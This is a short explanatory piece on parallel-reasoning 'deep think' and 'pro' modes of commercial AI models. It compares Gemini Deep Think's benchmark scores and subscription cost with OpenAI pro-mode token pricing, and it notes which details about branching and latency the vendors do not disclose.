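Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page lists scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, of 84.6% for the February 2026 version of Deep Think and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at high effort. The scores come from different model versions, so parallel reasoning may account for only part of the gap.

Deep Think came with Google's Ultra subscription, which cost $250 a month when the 2.5 version appeared in 2025. Because the price is flat, it doesn't show how much each question costs to answer. Google said the 2.5 version was faster than the one that took hours on Olympiad problems, but didn't give a typical time.

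OpenAI's equivalent is its "pro" mode. In September 2026, OpenAI's price list for business customers showed GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times the rates for GPT-6 Sol. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, describes pro mode on its *GPT-6 Astra Pro* page as the same model writing far more reasoning tokens, so a typical request costs several times more and takes much longer.

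The reseller doesn't say whether those extra tokens form parallel branches or one longer chain. Another reseller, WaveSpeedAI, says on its *openai/gpt-5.5-pro* page that the older GPT-5.5 Pro, priced at $30 and $180 per million tokens, uses "parallel test-time compute", but that isn't OpenAI's own description.

These descriptions all omit how many branches the model runs, whether the branches can read each other, what selects or merges the results, and how long a typical answer takes. Without knowing how many tokens each branch uses, outsiders can't compare either product with a single chain that uses the same total number of tokens.
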